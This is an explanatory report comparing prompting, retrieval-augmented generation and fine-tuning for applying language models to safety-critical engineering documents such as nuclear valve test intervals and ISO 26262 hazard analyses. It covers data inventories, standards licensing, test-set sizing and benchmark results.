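# Adapting language models to safety-critical engineering: prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning compared

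## What the three methods change, and what safety-critical engineering demands of them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. Engineers in nuclear power, the car industry, medical devices and civil works have begun to use LLMs on paperwork such as hazard tables, test plans, repair procedures and safety requirements. A general model is poorly suited to this work. Its training text contains little of a given plant's procedures or a manufacturer's hazard logs, because those are private, and it may contain several editions of a standard with no sign of which one applies. There are three methods of adapting a model to the work. Prompting means writing better instructions and examples into the model's input. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document collection for each question and adding the passages found to the input. Fine-tuning means training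 the model further on examples from the field.

### How a model arrives at an answer

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the first stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts wrongly. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Afterwards, the weights change only if someone trains the model again, not when a user types in a question.

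In use, the model takes in text as a series of tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Providers also price their models by the token. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. From the input and the weights the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. Each step therefore depends on

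p(next token | input so far, weights)

and an adaptation can act on either of two things. Prompting and RAG change the input; fine-tuning changes the weights, or adds trained ones. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, draw the same line for structural engineering.

The model doesn't look anything up during this procedure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many false answers to this. Spelling follows regular patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, and if it rarely or never appeared in the training data, the model tends to produce a plausible but false date, called a hallucination. A model is prone to the same error with the test interval for one type of valve, which is also hard to infer from patterns.

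Models differ in how readily they guess. OpenAI reports that, on one set of factual questions, its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and gave wrong answers 26% of the time. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, with about the same share of right answers. Declining is much safer than guessing, but it still leaves the engineer without the interval.

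### One question, three methods

Suppose an engineer at a US nuclear plant asks how often the plant must test a motor-operated valve. The rules are in a code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes into law, edition by edition. They differ by type of valve, and Power Magazine lists separate mandatory appendices for pressure relief devices, check valves and motor-operated valves.

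The rules also change. The NRC's final rule *Incorporation by Reference of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Codes* replaced quarterly tests of motor-operated valves with less frequent ones. The NRC (2024) adopted the code's 2022 edition from 30 September 2024, but the newest edition does not necessarily apply to every plant. Under the rule text in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the edition depends on when the plant's "code of record interval" began. The NRC has since extended that interval from ten years to two consecutive testing intervals. The right answer about how often to test a valve therefore depends on the valve, the edition and a date in the plant's files.

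An unadapted model receives only the question. Its training text probably included a good deal about valves written under the quarterly rule, but it contained nothing about this plant's dates, so the error to expect is a confident "every three months."

Prompting adds instructions to the same question, such as to name the edition, cite the clause and say if the answer is unknown. The engineer may also add a few worked questions and answers (few-shot examples). These additions shape the reply, but they don't supply the interval unless the engineer pastes in the clause, which means finding it by hand first. Without the clause, the model can still produce a wrong number from its weights. Rewording the question can also bring quite a different answer, as Bogachov and Zhao (2025) note in *A Lightweight Multi-Expert Generative Language Model System*.

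Before RAG can be used, software splits each document into passages called chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. It stores these in a database called a vector store. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings and adds their text to the model's input. The input might then contain the question and four passages from the code and the plant's test programme, ideally each with its title and edition.

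OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* distinguishes two ways retrieval can fail. The search may return the wrong text, such as the check-valve appendix or a superseded edition of the right appendix, whose wording can be so close to the current edition's that their embeddings are nearly identical. Or the search may return the right passage and the model may misuse it. Bogachov and Zhao point out that a model also sometimes answers even when none of the passages contains the answer.

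Fine-tuning takes place before users ask the model questions. The plant collects labelled examples, each pairing an input with an answer that a qualified person has approved, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces those answers. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. QLoRA also stores the frozen model in 4-bit numbers to save memory. Some teams skip the labelling and train on raw documents, which is called continued pre-training.

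Once in service, the fine-tuned model again receives only the question. If training succeeded, it produces the interval from its weights, with no document to check it against. When the plant moves to a new edition, the model keeps giving the old interval until someone retrains it.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small models on 8,000 facts the models already answered correctly and 8,000 they did not. The models learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data. As they went on to learn the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had previously answered correctly fell by about 15 points. There was no such fall when the researchers left out the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists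 three earlier controlled studies in which training on unfamiliar facts increased hallucinations.

Invented names that resembled real ones disrupted the model's answers about real places, while random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. Valve types with near-identical names seem likely to cause the same problem, though Kaplan and colleagues tested no engineering terms. They also found that adding a training penalty to keep the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy cut the loss to about 2 points.

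### Facts, skill and form

Answering the valve question requires a fact, but plenty of safety work requires skill or correct form. Car makers need both when they carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under the standard ISO 26262. For each hazardous event, the team assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D, or the label QM where no special level applies. Rating events as an experienced assessor does is a skill that a newcomer won't have just from consulting the standard. The finished table must also have the correct form, with every column present, only permitted values in the cells and an identifier on each row.

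Form, facts and skill need different checks. A short program can test form, while facts must be compared with the source document. Testing skill requires experts' own answers for comparison. Because experts' time is expensive, some teams have an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, do the grading, but the judge must be checked too.

OpenAI uses a coarser division, between what a model lacks in context and how consistently it behaves. It compares this to an exam, where a student can bring the textbook or can have attended six months of classes. The textbook supplies facts, while the classes teach skill and form. Skill and form seem worth separating, because clear instructions and a checking program may be enough for form but do much less for judgement.

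This suggests, as an expectation still to be tested, that RAG should suit facts and prompting should suit form. Fine-tuning for form would be the fallback when the model keeps departing from the required format or the instructions grow too long. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists consistent formatting and shorter prompts among the reasons to fine-tune. For skill, worked examples in the prompt are the first method to try. Fine-tuning should improve skill more when there are enough labelled examples, but safety work seldom has enough.

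Some early evidence is consistent with this. OpenAI tested GPT-4, now an old model, on correcting Icelandic sentences, a task that depends more on practice than on facts. The model scored 62 out of 100 for overlap with the reference corrections when unaided, 70 with three examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model lowered the score by four points.

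In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing*, Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy by putting 200 questions about industrial 3D printing to three versions of one model. Experts judged the RAG version's answer more accurate than the unadapted model's in 75.5% of cases. They judged the answer from a version fine-tuned on raw text more accurate than the unadapted model's in 5.6%. Raw text is poor material for fine-tuning, however, so this result is stronger evidence against fine-tuning on raw text than against fine-tuning in general.

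Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found the opposite order. They asked multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which postdated the models' training. One model, Mistral-7B, got 28% right unaided, 32% after training on raw text, 65% with RAG and 81% after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. But the researchers drew the training and test questions from the same event descriptions, so the fine-tuned model had been trained on questions closely related to those in the test. It also had an output layer built for choosing among the options, which the RAG version lacked. Few plants could write approved practice questions on every clause they will ever consult, but one that did might get the same benefit, at least until the next edition.

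It is sensible to give calculation to ordinary software rather than rely on any of the three methods. Jeon and colleagues built a system of five agents, each a model with a fixed job, that estimates how likely a structural component is to fail. They fine-tuned only the agent that picks the type of calculation. That choice is a skill, since the agent has to make it before any results exist. Conventional solver code produces every number, and a person confirms the main decisions.

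*Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (Fan, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a similar finding in pile design. ChatGPT's results agreed with the design standard when it wrote code for the calculation, but it made errors when it worked through the arithmetic in prose.

### What safety-critical work demands

Safety-critical engineering is the design, analysis and maintenance of systems whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. A language model could help engineers with documents, such as by finding a clause or drafting a hazard table that a person then reads, or it could control equipment directly, such as by opening a valve. This comparison covers only the first role.

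A technician who trusts a maintenance plan with a wrong interval will service the valve at the wrong time. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) therefore sort engineering uses of LLMs by how independently the model acts, how much depends on its output and how easily people can inspect that output. They warn equally against relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason.

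Safety work needs traceable sources. US quality rules for nuclear plants, as the NRC summarises them, require inspections that compare work with documented instructions and procedures. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to LLM drafts for medical devices. They say each proposed hazard or risk control should link to the document, version and requirement behind it. The version matters because standards have many editions, and for an engineer the current one is the edition that binds the plant today. One list in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains 57 ASME editions and addenda.

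Confidentiality depends more on where the model runs than on the method. A RAG system that calls an outside service sends company passages to that service with every question, and fine-tuning in the cloud sends out the whole training set. Many firms will want to keep their data on site, which favours open-weight models because anyone can download and run them locally. Market changes also favour these models for fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's published timeline, even existing customers will be unable to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

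Average accuracy is a poor guide where errors are rare and severe. A system that answers 98 questions in 100 correctly may still be unusable if the two it gets wrong concern relief valves. Gangopadhyay and colleagues give the example of an infusion pump, where a late alarm for a blocked line can leave a patient without the drug. Severe harm of this sort often arises from unusual combinations of device, user and patient, and LLMs may miss these combinations while repeating the obvious hazards.

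A named, qualified person therefore has to answer for the result. In the process that Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose, an expert inspects the evidence, accepts, rejects or edits each item, and records the reason for important decisions. The model never decides whether a device is safe. Formal approval rules add further requirements, but someone must be accountable whichever of the three methods is used.

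The methods also differ in what they require of a firm. In 2025, Fan and colleagues thought RAG too complex for most practising geotechnical engineers, whereas OpenAI reports that many of its largest customers' systems used only prompting and RAG. *ARIA* (2026), a paper on an engineering teaching assistant, credits RAG with keeping information current and answers traceable. Sagor and colleagues find fine-tuned models weak in both respects. A firm can also combine the methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model on examples that include retrieved passages.

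| | Prompting | RAG | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Instructions and a few approved examples | A clean document collection with editions marked | A larger set of labelled examples |
| Computing | Nothing beyond ordinary use | A vector store and longer inputs | A training run, then a place to host the adapted model |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the field and patient testing | Document preparation and search | Machine learning, plus experts to approve examples |
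| Ease of updating | Easy: edit the text | Fairly easy: replace the document and index it again | Hard: retrain and test again |
| Traceability | Weak, unless the prompt contains the source text | Good, if the system shows its passages and their editions | Poor: the answer comes from the weights |

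## Taking stock of the data, and why fine-tuning is rare

A firm should take stock of its data before choosing a method, because RAG does little without usable documents and fine-tuning needs approved examples that the firm may not have. Reference text, such as standards, manuals and procedures, contains the rules. Records, such as incident reports, defect tickets and maintenance logs, describe what happened. Labelled examples include approved hazard analyses and exam questions with official answers, such as those for reactor operators.

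For each item, the inventory should give the amount, the format, the owner and any limits on use. For labelled examples it should also name who approved them, and when. A car-parts supplier's list might begin like this, with invented quantities:

| Material | Amount | Condition and access | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | One set | Licensed PDFs, no AI use allowed | None until the firm buys a further licence |
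| Company safety procedures | 140 documents | Word files with editions marked | RAG, or extracts in a prompt |
| Defect tickets | 30,000 | Short free text, with customer names | RAG after cleaning, or cases for experts to label |
| Approved hazard analyses | 200 | Spreadsheets from several projects | Testing, prompt examples or training |

It also helps to know what software produced each document. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system that helps engineers at two gas power plants trace why a turbine shut down. The team began with a 6,979-page PDF of one controller's logic, the format engineers usually exchanged, and used a model that reads images to turn each page into a map of signals. The model got 75% of the equations right on a 100-page sample but only 36% over the whole document, and only about half of the connections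 it reported were correct. Most of the pages weren't diagrams, and the model couldn't follow connections from one page to the next.

The team then asked the controls engineers, who pointed them to a structured export from the software that had produced the PDF. Ordinary code loaded the export in under ten seconds. Processing the PDF had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end graphics processors and cost about $124, though the staff time spent building the abandoned version was probably the greater loss.

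### Reference text and its licences

Reference text is mainly used for RAG, though a short extract can also go into a prompt. Someone must turn the text into questions and answers before it can be used for fine-tuning. Many manuals exist only as scans, and old editions are often stored with current ones. Even a clean, current standard may be unusable because of its licence.

ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* forbid buyers to use its standards for AI without a separate licence. The ban covers training, fine-tuning, embedding, prompting and summarising, so it applies to RAG and even to pasting a single clause of ISO 26262 into a prompt. A single-user licence also bars storing the text on shared systems, which would rule out a shared vector store even without the AI ban. The firm's own procedures need checking too, since ISO requires an additional licence to reproduce its text in them.

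Other publishers have different policies. ASTM International, which publishes standards for materials and testing, prohibits entering its standards into any AI tool and says it will suspend the access of licensees who do. DIN Media, which sells German standards, excluded AI use from its normal terms but announced an AI licence for late 2025. At a July forum held by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), speakers described policies ranging from outright prohibition to trials and paid licensing, and some described AI products already running on licensed standards. A firm can therefore sometimes get permission, but it should do so before building an index.

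### Records

Records can serve all three methods. A search can find earlier failures like the present one, and experts can turn selected records into labelled examples for prompts or fine-tuning. The wording of the records is often an obstacle. *Plant Memory* (2026), a paper on maintenance work orders, cites earlier research in which general-purpose language tools failed on such text because of its vocabulary, brevity and unstated context. An entry like "P-101B seal again, see last wk" is nearly useless to anyone outside the crew that wrote it.

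Many records carry a failure code that could serve as a training label, but these codes can be wrong. According to the *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026), poorly described work on a turbine's pitch system, which sets the angle of the blades, may remain under old rotor or hydraulic codes. A model trained on those codes would learn the same errors. A model could instead propose better codes for experts to correct, but the same paper cites experiments in which wrong suggestions impaired people's judgement. It seems safer for experts to label at least a sample before they see any suggestions.

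Even large collections contain few severe cases. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) describes 7,094 radiotherapy incident reports from one institution, of which 15.6%, or about 1,100, were of high severity. A second collection, SAFRON, had 1,684 reports, but only 571 had a severity label. The first collection rated severity from 0 to 4, while SAFRON used six named levels from "minor" to "critical". To use both, the researchers reduced each scale to low and high, which put every SAFRON report above "minor" in the high group. Pooling records this way adds examples but can erase the distinction between critical incidents and less serious ones, which engineers care about most.

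Researchers in other fields report similar gaps. *ABEX-RAT* (2025), a paper on classifying workplace accident reports, describes the shortage of training data for rare accident types as an open problem. Frontiers Journals' *Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of a review of reliability engineering, warns that imbalanced and incomplete failure data can bias a model's predictions.

### Labelled examples

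Labelled examples are the most versatile data, since they can be used to test any method, demonstrate a task in a prompt or train a model's weights. They are also the hardest to get. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (Anwar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Ontario Power Generation, reports that the industry has plenty of unstructured text but few annotated examples. Security rules restrict who may see the text, so even labelling it carries risk. In requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a system must do, *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (Motger, Catot and Franch, 2025) counts 62 public datasets across 45 studies but still describes data scarcity as a widely reported limitation.

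An archive of signed-off hazard analyses can fill part of the gap, but engineers can still reasonably disagree about some of the labels. In a car HARA, the team rates each hazardous event for severity, for exposure (how likely the driving situation is) and for controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). A table in ISO 26262 then converts the three ratings into an ASIL. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. For example, a car may drive over level crossings often but only briefly each time, so two careful engineers can rate the exposure differently.

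*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that ratings vary between raters, and between repeated ratings by the same person, even when good statistics are available. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' *SAFARI* (2026), a set of industrial HARA cases, two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. They were reviewing existing analyses, and engineers starting from scratch would probably agree less often.

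Gangopadhyay and colleagues advise recording disagreements between experts. This means storing each expert's rating and reason beside the final label. A team can then check whether the engineers disagreed on a case the model got "wrong".

### What 90 papers used

The best count of adaptation methods in safety engineering comes from the same paper by Gangopadhyay and colleagues. They searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar for papers combining LLM terms with safety-engineering terms, and checked the references of the papers they selected. They last updated the search in May 2026.

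Each included paper applies LLMs to a safety-engineering task or discusses doing so. The team excluded work on general AI safety, clinical diagnosis, cybersecurity without safety analysis, automation without LLMs, and documentation with no safety task. The search returned more than 200 papers. After the team removed duplicates and screened titles, keywords, abstracts and use cases, 90 remained, all published between 2023 and 2026. The team calls this a structured review, not a full systematic one.

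| Safety task | Prompting | RAG | Knowledge graph | Fine-tuning | Discussion only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 29 |
| HARA | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Fault tree analysis | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Assurance cases | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| System-theoretic process analysis | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| General safety analysis | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
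| **Total** | **38** | **15** | **8** | **3** | **26** | **90** |

FMEA lists how each part can fail and what effects each failure has. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its causes, and system-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe control actions. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A knowledge graph stores facts as linked items, such as a pump, its failure modes and their effects, and a model can use those links much as it uses retrieved text.

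Besides the 26 discussion papers, 64 papers built something. Of those, 38 (59%) relied mainly on prompting, 15 (23%) on RAG, 8 (13%) on knowledge graphs and 3 (5%) on fine-tuning. No HARA paper relied mainly on fine-tuning. RAG was the most common main method only in FMEA, perhaps because FMEAs reuse so much from earlier failure records.

The reviewers sorted each paper by the method behind its main contribution and settled borderline cases by discussion. A system that retrieved documents and also fine-tuned a small model for one step could therefore count as RAG. Fine-tuning can be a minor part of a larger design, as in the structural-reliability system that Jeon and colleagues built, where one of five agents was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning was the main method in three papers, but more may have used it.

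The review's low count for fine-tuning applies to safety analysis, not to engineering in general. Fine-tuning has had successes in neighbouring work, and Frontiers Journals cites better fault diagnosis in bridge cranes as one example.

### Why so few papers fine-tune

Labelled examples are scarce in safety engineering, which is the usual explanation for why fine-tuning is rare. But the scarcity doesn't prove that researchers chose prompting because of it.

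Fine-tuning is a minority choice in other industries too, which gives some reason to doubt explanations specific to safety engineering. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on case studies of 20 deployed LLM systems, in areas such as insurance, human resources and software maintenance. Fourteen used models without further training, five fine-tuned on labelled examples and one used reinforcement learning. Two of the teams said that existing models already met their needs. The 25% share for fine-tuning is well above the review's 5%, but it includes any use of fine-tuning, while the review's figure includes only cases where it was the dominant method.

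Much of the label shortage comes from how much expert time labelling takes. In *Beyond Words* (2024), two experts took 211 and 148 minutes to write one security risk analysis each, and three reviewers averaged 38 minutes to check one. The sample is small and the field is different, but the times give a sense of scale. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, teams in regulated fields reported spending months collecting and labelling data just to build a test set. Prompting and RAG also need expert-approved test cases, so expert time can explain why fine-tuning is rare only through the extra examples that training requires.

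Confidentiality explains the rarity of fine-tuning less well for companies than for universities. It keeps plant data from outside researchers, who write many of the papers, so it could well reduce the number of published fine-tuning studies. But a company can train a model on its own premises. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a nuclear language model small enough to train and run on a single graphics processor, with no outside connection. The paper shows that a model can be trained and run privately, but doesn't establish that so small a model is good enough for safety work.

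Some of the strongest models are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the provider and can fine-tune them only if the provider offers it. Of the 20 case studies, 17 used closed models. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired products, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that hadn't used it before. This change came too late to explain why fine-tuning is rare in a review whose search ended the same month, but it will matter more for future projects. Hosted fine-tuning hasn't disappeared, though. Microsoft has extended training of two 2024 models for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

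Practitioners gave the fast replacement of base models as a reason for not fine-tuning, so this explanation has more direct support. Teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* said that fine-tuning took substantial effort and that they had to pay for retraining when model versions changed. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. It shut down fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, a model dated April 2025, on 23 October 2026, and recommended a newer model without the customer's training as the replacement. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't face a shutdown date, but its model still falls behind newer ones.

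Fine-tuning may also be rare simply because many of the 90 papers were feasibility studies, and a researcher can try a prompt in an afternoon. The counts are consistent with all of these causes, so they can't show which ones are responsible. Asking the researchers behind the 64 working systems why they chose their method would be more informative.

The reason a firm hasn't fine-tuned a model affects what it should do next. If it has too few labels, paying for more expert hours may make fine-tuning possible. If the obstacle is that the base model will be withdrawn in 18 months, more labels won't solve the problem, though the firm can reuse them to train and test the successor.

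### Dividing 200 approved hazard analyses

Suppose a car supplier has 200 approved HARA cases, each covering one hazardous event and requiring two hours of expert time. That is 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks for one engineer. Suppose also that 20 of the cases are rated ASIL D. That share may be too high, since none of the *SAFARI* cases are rated above ASIL C.

The team should set the test cases aside before anyone writes a prompt. Otherwise people will adjust the system until it does well on cases they have already seen, and the final score will flatter it. The team also needs development cases, on which it can compare versions of the system as often as it likes. One reasonable division, with the same share of severe cases in each part, is:

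| Purpose | Cases | Of which ASIL D | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | 80 | 8 | 160 |
| Development | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| Prompt examples or training | 80 | 8 | 160 |

Eighty cases are plenty for prompting, because a prompt may need only three or five examples and the team can choose the clearest. But 80 is a small number for fine-tuning, given that OpenAI's Icelandic correction test used 1,000 examples for a much simpler task. Only eight of the 80 cases are labelled ASIL D, so a model that never assigned ASIL D could still match 90% of the training labels.

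The test has the same weakness. Suppose the system rates all eight severe test cases correctly. If *n* is the number of severe cases tested without an error, the highest true error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight cases this limit is 31%, so even a perfect score would leave open the possibility that the system misrates nearly a third of severe events. Moving four more severe cases into the test lowers the limit to 22%. Using all 20 lowers it to 14% but leaves none for examples or training. To get below 5%, the team would need to test 59 severe cases without an error. With one severe case in ten, that means about 590 analyses and 1,180 expert hours.

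A team that plans to use prompting or RAG needs few severe cases as examples, so it should probably put 12 of the 20 in the test set. It must then report results for severe and ordinary cases separately, because the test set will no longer contain them in their normal proportions.

Cases from one vehicle project often share wording and assumptions. If some go into training and others into the test, the system can score well by copying, much as the fine-tuned model in Yang and colleagues' comparison benefited from closely related questions. All cases from a project should therefore go into the same set, even if this makes the split less balanced. The company's private cases also make a better test than published ones, which may have been in the model's training data, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn.

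The team can get more from the 120 cases outside the test by using cross-validation. The team divides these cases into five groups of about 24, trains on four groups and checks the result on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has served once as the check. All the severe cases outside the test then contribute to both training and checking, but each version compared needs five training runs.

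A second engineer should rate the 80 test cases without seeing the first set of ratings, which adds up to 160 hours. If the two engineers agree on 90% of the cases, a model that matches the approved label on 88% is about as consistent as a colleague, although its errors may be more dangerous. Synthetic examples, which a model writes from existing text, can enlarge the training set, but the test cases should remain real cases that experts have approved.

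## Prompting with instructions and worked examples

Prompting is the cheapest of the three methods to try, but it still takes some care. Suppose a car supplier's engineers must analyse the hazards of an electric parking brake. A hurried first prompt might read:

> List the hazards of an electric parking brake and give their ASILs.

Any current model will answer this fluently, but it has to guess the type of car, the malfunctions of interest and the meaning of each rating, and it may lay out its answer differently every time. A more useful prompt would be:

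> You are drafting rows of a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, and a functional safety engineer will check every row. The system is a passenger car with an automatic gearbox. Consider only one malfunction: the parking brake releases without a command. In situation P-01, the car is parked facing downhill with nobody in it. In situation P-02, it is stopped on an uphill ramp with the driver in the seat. For each situation, describe the hazardous event and propose ratings for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), using only the company rating guide. Do not assign an ASIL or add situations. Return one row per situation with these columns: ID, hazardous event, persons at risk, S, E, C, missing information, reasons. If the material does not settle a rating, write UNKNOWN and name the fact you need. Do not give any figure that is not in the material. The system description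 (version 3.2), the rating guide (edition 4) and three approved rows for similar situations follow.

The opening lines of a prompt give the model a role and a reader. This mostly affects the vocabulary and level of detail of the answer, and calling the model an expert doesn't give it an expert's knowledge. In *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025), a model switched to the terms of US defence planning once the prompt named a defence audience.

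The next paragraph narrows the task to one malfunction and a fixed list of situations, so the engineer can see at once whether a row is missing. It also removes the ASIL from the model's task, because a few lines of code can look it up from the three ratings without error.

The system description supplies facts that change the ratings. For example, a released brake may do no harm if an automatic gearbox in Park also holds the car. The description should carry a version number, because a hazard analysis of last year's design can look sound. The rating guide should be the firm's own text, cleared for this use, because ISO's terms forbid pasting in the standard without an AI licence.

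Fixed columns and permitted values let a program reject a row with an invalid value such as "C4". The reasons come last so that they can't alter the rating, since a model writes one token at a time. They help the reviewer but don't prove how the model arrived at the rating.

The permission to write UNKNOWN addresses a fault that is hard to see in a polished document. Topcu and colleagues prompted several older models to write parts of a systems engineering case study that experts had already written. When the prompts were written carefully, text-comparison software couldn't distinguish the models' versions from the experts'. But when Topcu and colleagues read the models' versions closely, they found requirements fixed too early, unsupported numbers and needless detail.

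In the parking brake example, the prompt doesn't specify whether the gearbox is in Park in situation P-01, and a good answer would mention that omission. A team can test the instruction by deleting a necessary fact from several development cases and counting how often the model's answer identifies the missing fact.

### Choosing the worked examples

Worked examples show the model how the firm applies its own guide. The simplest approach is to put the same few examples in every prompt. Alternatively, software can use the same kind of search as RAG to find the archived, approved cases most similar to the new one and insert them in the prompt. For P-01, it might return two cases of parked cars rolling away and one of a trailer coming loose.

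With similar examples, the model may also copy a rating from a case that differs in the one detail that matters. Including a contrasting pair, such as the same slope with and without a driver in the seat, therefore seems wise. The prompt should also include the reasons experts gave for their ratings.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared prompts with and without worked examples on six general reasoning tasks, using 200 test questions for each. GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.5% with instructions alone, 76.9% with 300 fixed examples in the prompt, and 78.3% with the five most similar examples from that pool of 300. Five examples selected for similarity therefore did at least as well as 300 fixed ones, with a far shorter prompt.

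The benefit of examples depended heavily on the task. Accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 54.5% to 66.0% with retrieved examples, while on yes-or-no questions about a passage nothing beat plain instructions. Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best set-ups on each task. These were often two versions of the same method, so their tests don't show whether examples are better than none.

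Examples can also reduce accuracy. In *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o classified 88.4% of citations correctly with no examples, 81.4% with one and 78.8% with five. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy hardly changed. Neither study involved engineering, so they support only a modest recommendation to test zero, three and five examples on the development cases before choosing a number.

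### Splitting the analysis into checked steps

A full hazard analysis is too long for one prompt. If the model misunderstands the system at the start, the mistake carries into every later row, and the engineer finds out only after reading the whole table. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), an early paper on automotive HARA, proposed a pipeline of prompts instead.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built this idea into its Hazard Identification Tool. According to *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the engineer first gives the tool a short account of the system and its surroundings. The tool turns this into a system description and a list of requirements, which the engineer reviews. The tool proposes hazards only after this review, in a fixed format that the engineer can check line by line. It also uses RAG to add safety knowledge to the prompts.

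The institute tried its approach on a small manufacturing case involving people and machines working together. It reports a better and more clearly structured hazard list than an off-the-shelf model produced, with less expert effort than a traditional workshop required. The list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. Because the trial compared the whole tool with a plain model, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checkpoints and how much from retrieval.

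A related tool, AS-PHALT, also supports risk assessment. According to Fraunhofer IKS's blog post *AS-PHALT*, the tool proposes values for severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability after the engineer has reviewed the hazards and removed any duplicates or irrelevant ones. It then calculates safety integrity levels from these values. Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* page presents the tool as a proof of concept.

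Fraunhofer IESE, a sister institute, puts a checkpoint even earlier. In its tool LASAR, engineers filter the catalogue of driving situations themselves so that the model can't leave out an important one. This is probably a good use of an engineer's time, because an omission gives the reviewer nothing to look at and is therefore harder to catch than a wrong row.

### SAFARI, a test on 3,000 industrial cases

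The Fraunhofer trial was small, and its published results included no error rates. SAFARI, which Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, is much larger, with 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects. All the cases concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force or torque that nobody asked for. The situations vary in factors such as road layout, weather, speed and the position of other road users. The researchers split the cases into 1,600 for training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

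The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each prompt contained three examples retrieved from the training cases and brief instructions about the format. The model described the hazardous event and rated its severity, exposure and controllability, and these ratings determined the ASIL. In a second set of runs, the researchers used the same examples but asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

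The main score is macro-F1. For a single ASIL, precision P is the share of cases given that level that truly have it, and recall R is the share of cases truly at that level that the model found. Their combination is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 70 of 100 cases are QM, and that A, B and C have ten each. A program that always answers QM is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three levels, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

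The best macro-F1 for ASIL in SAFARI was 0.261, from GPT-5.5 with examples only. SAFARI's mix of levels isn't the one in this invented case, but the comparison shows how low the score is. A few of the results:

| Set-up | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, with written reasoning | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
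| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
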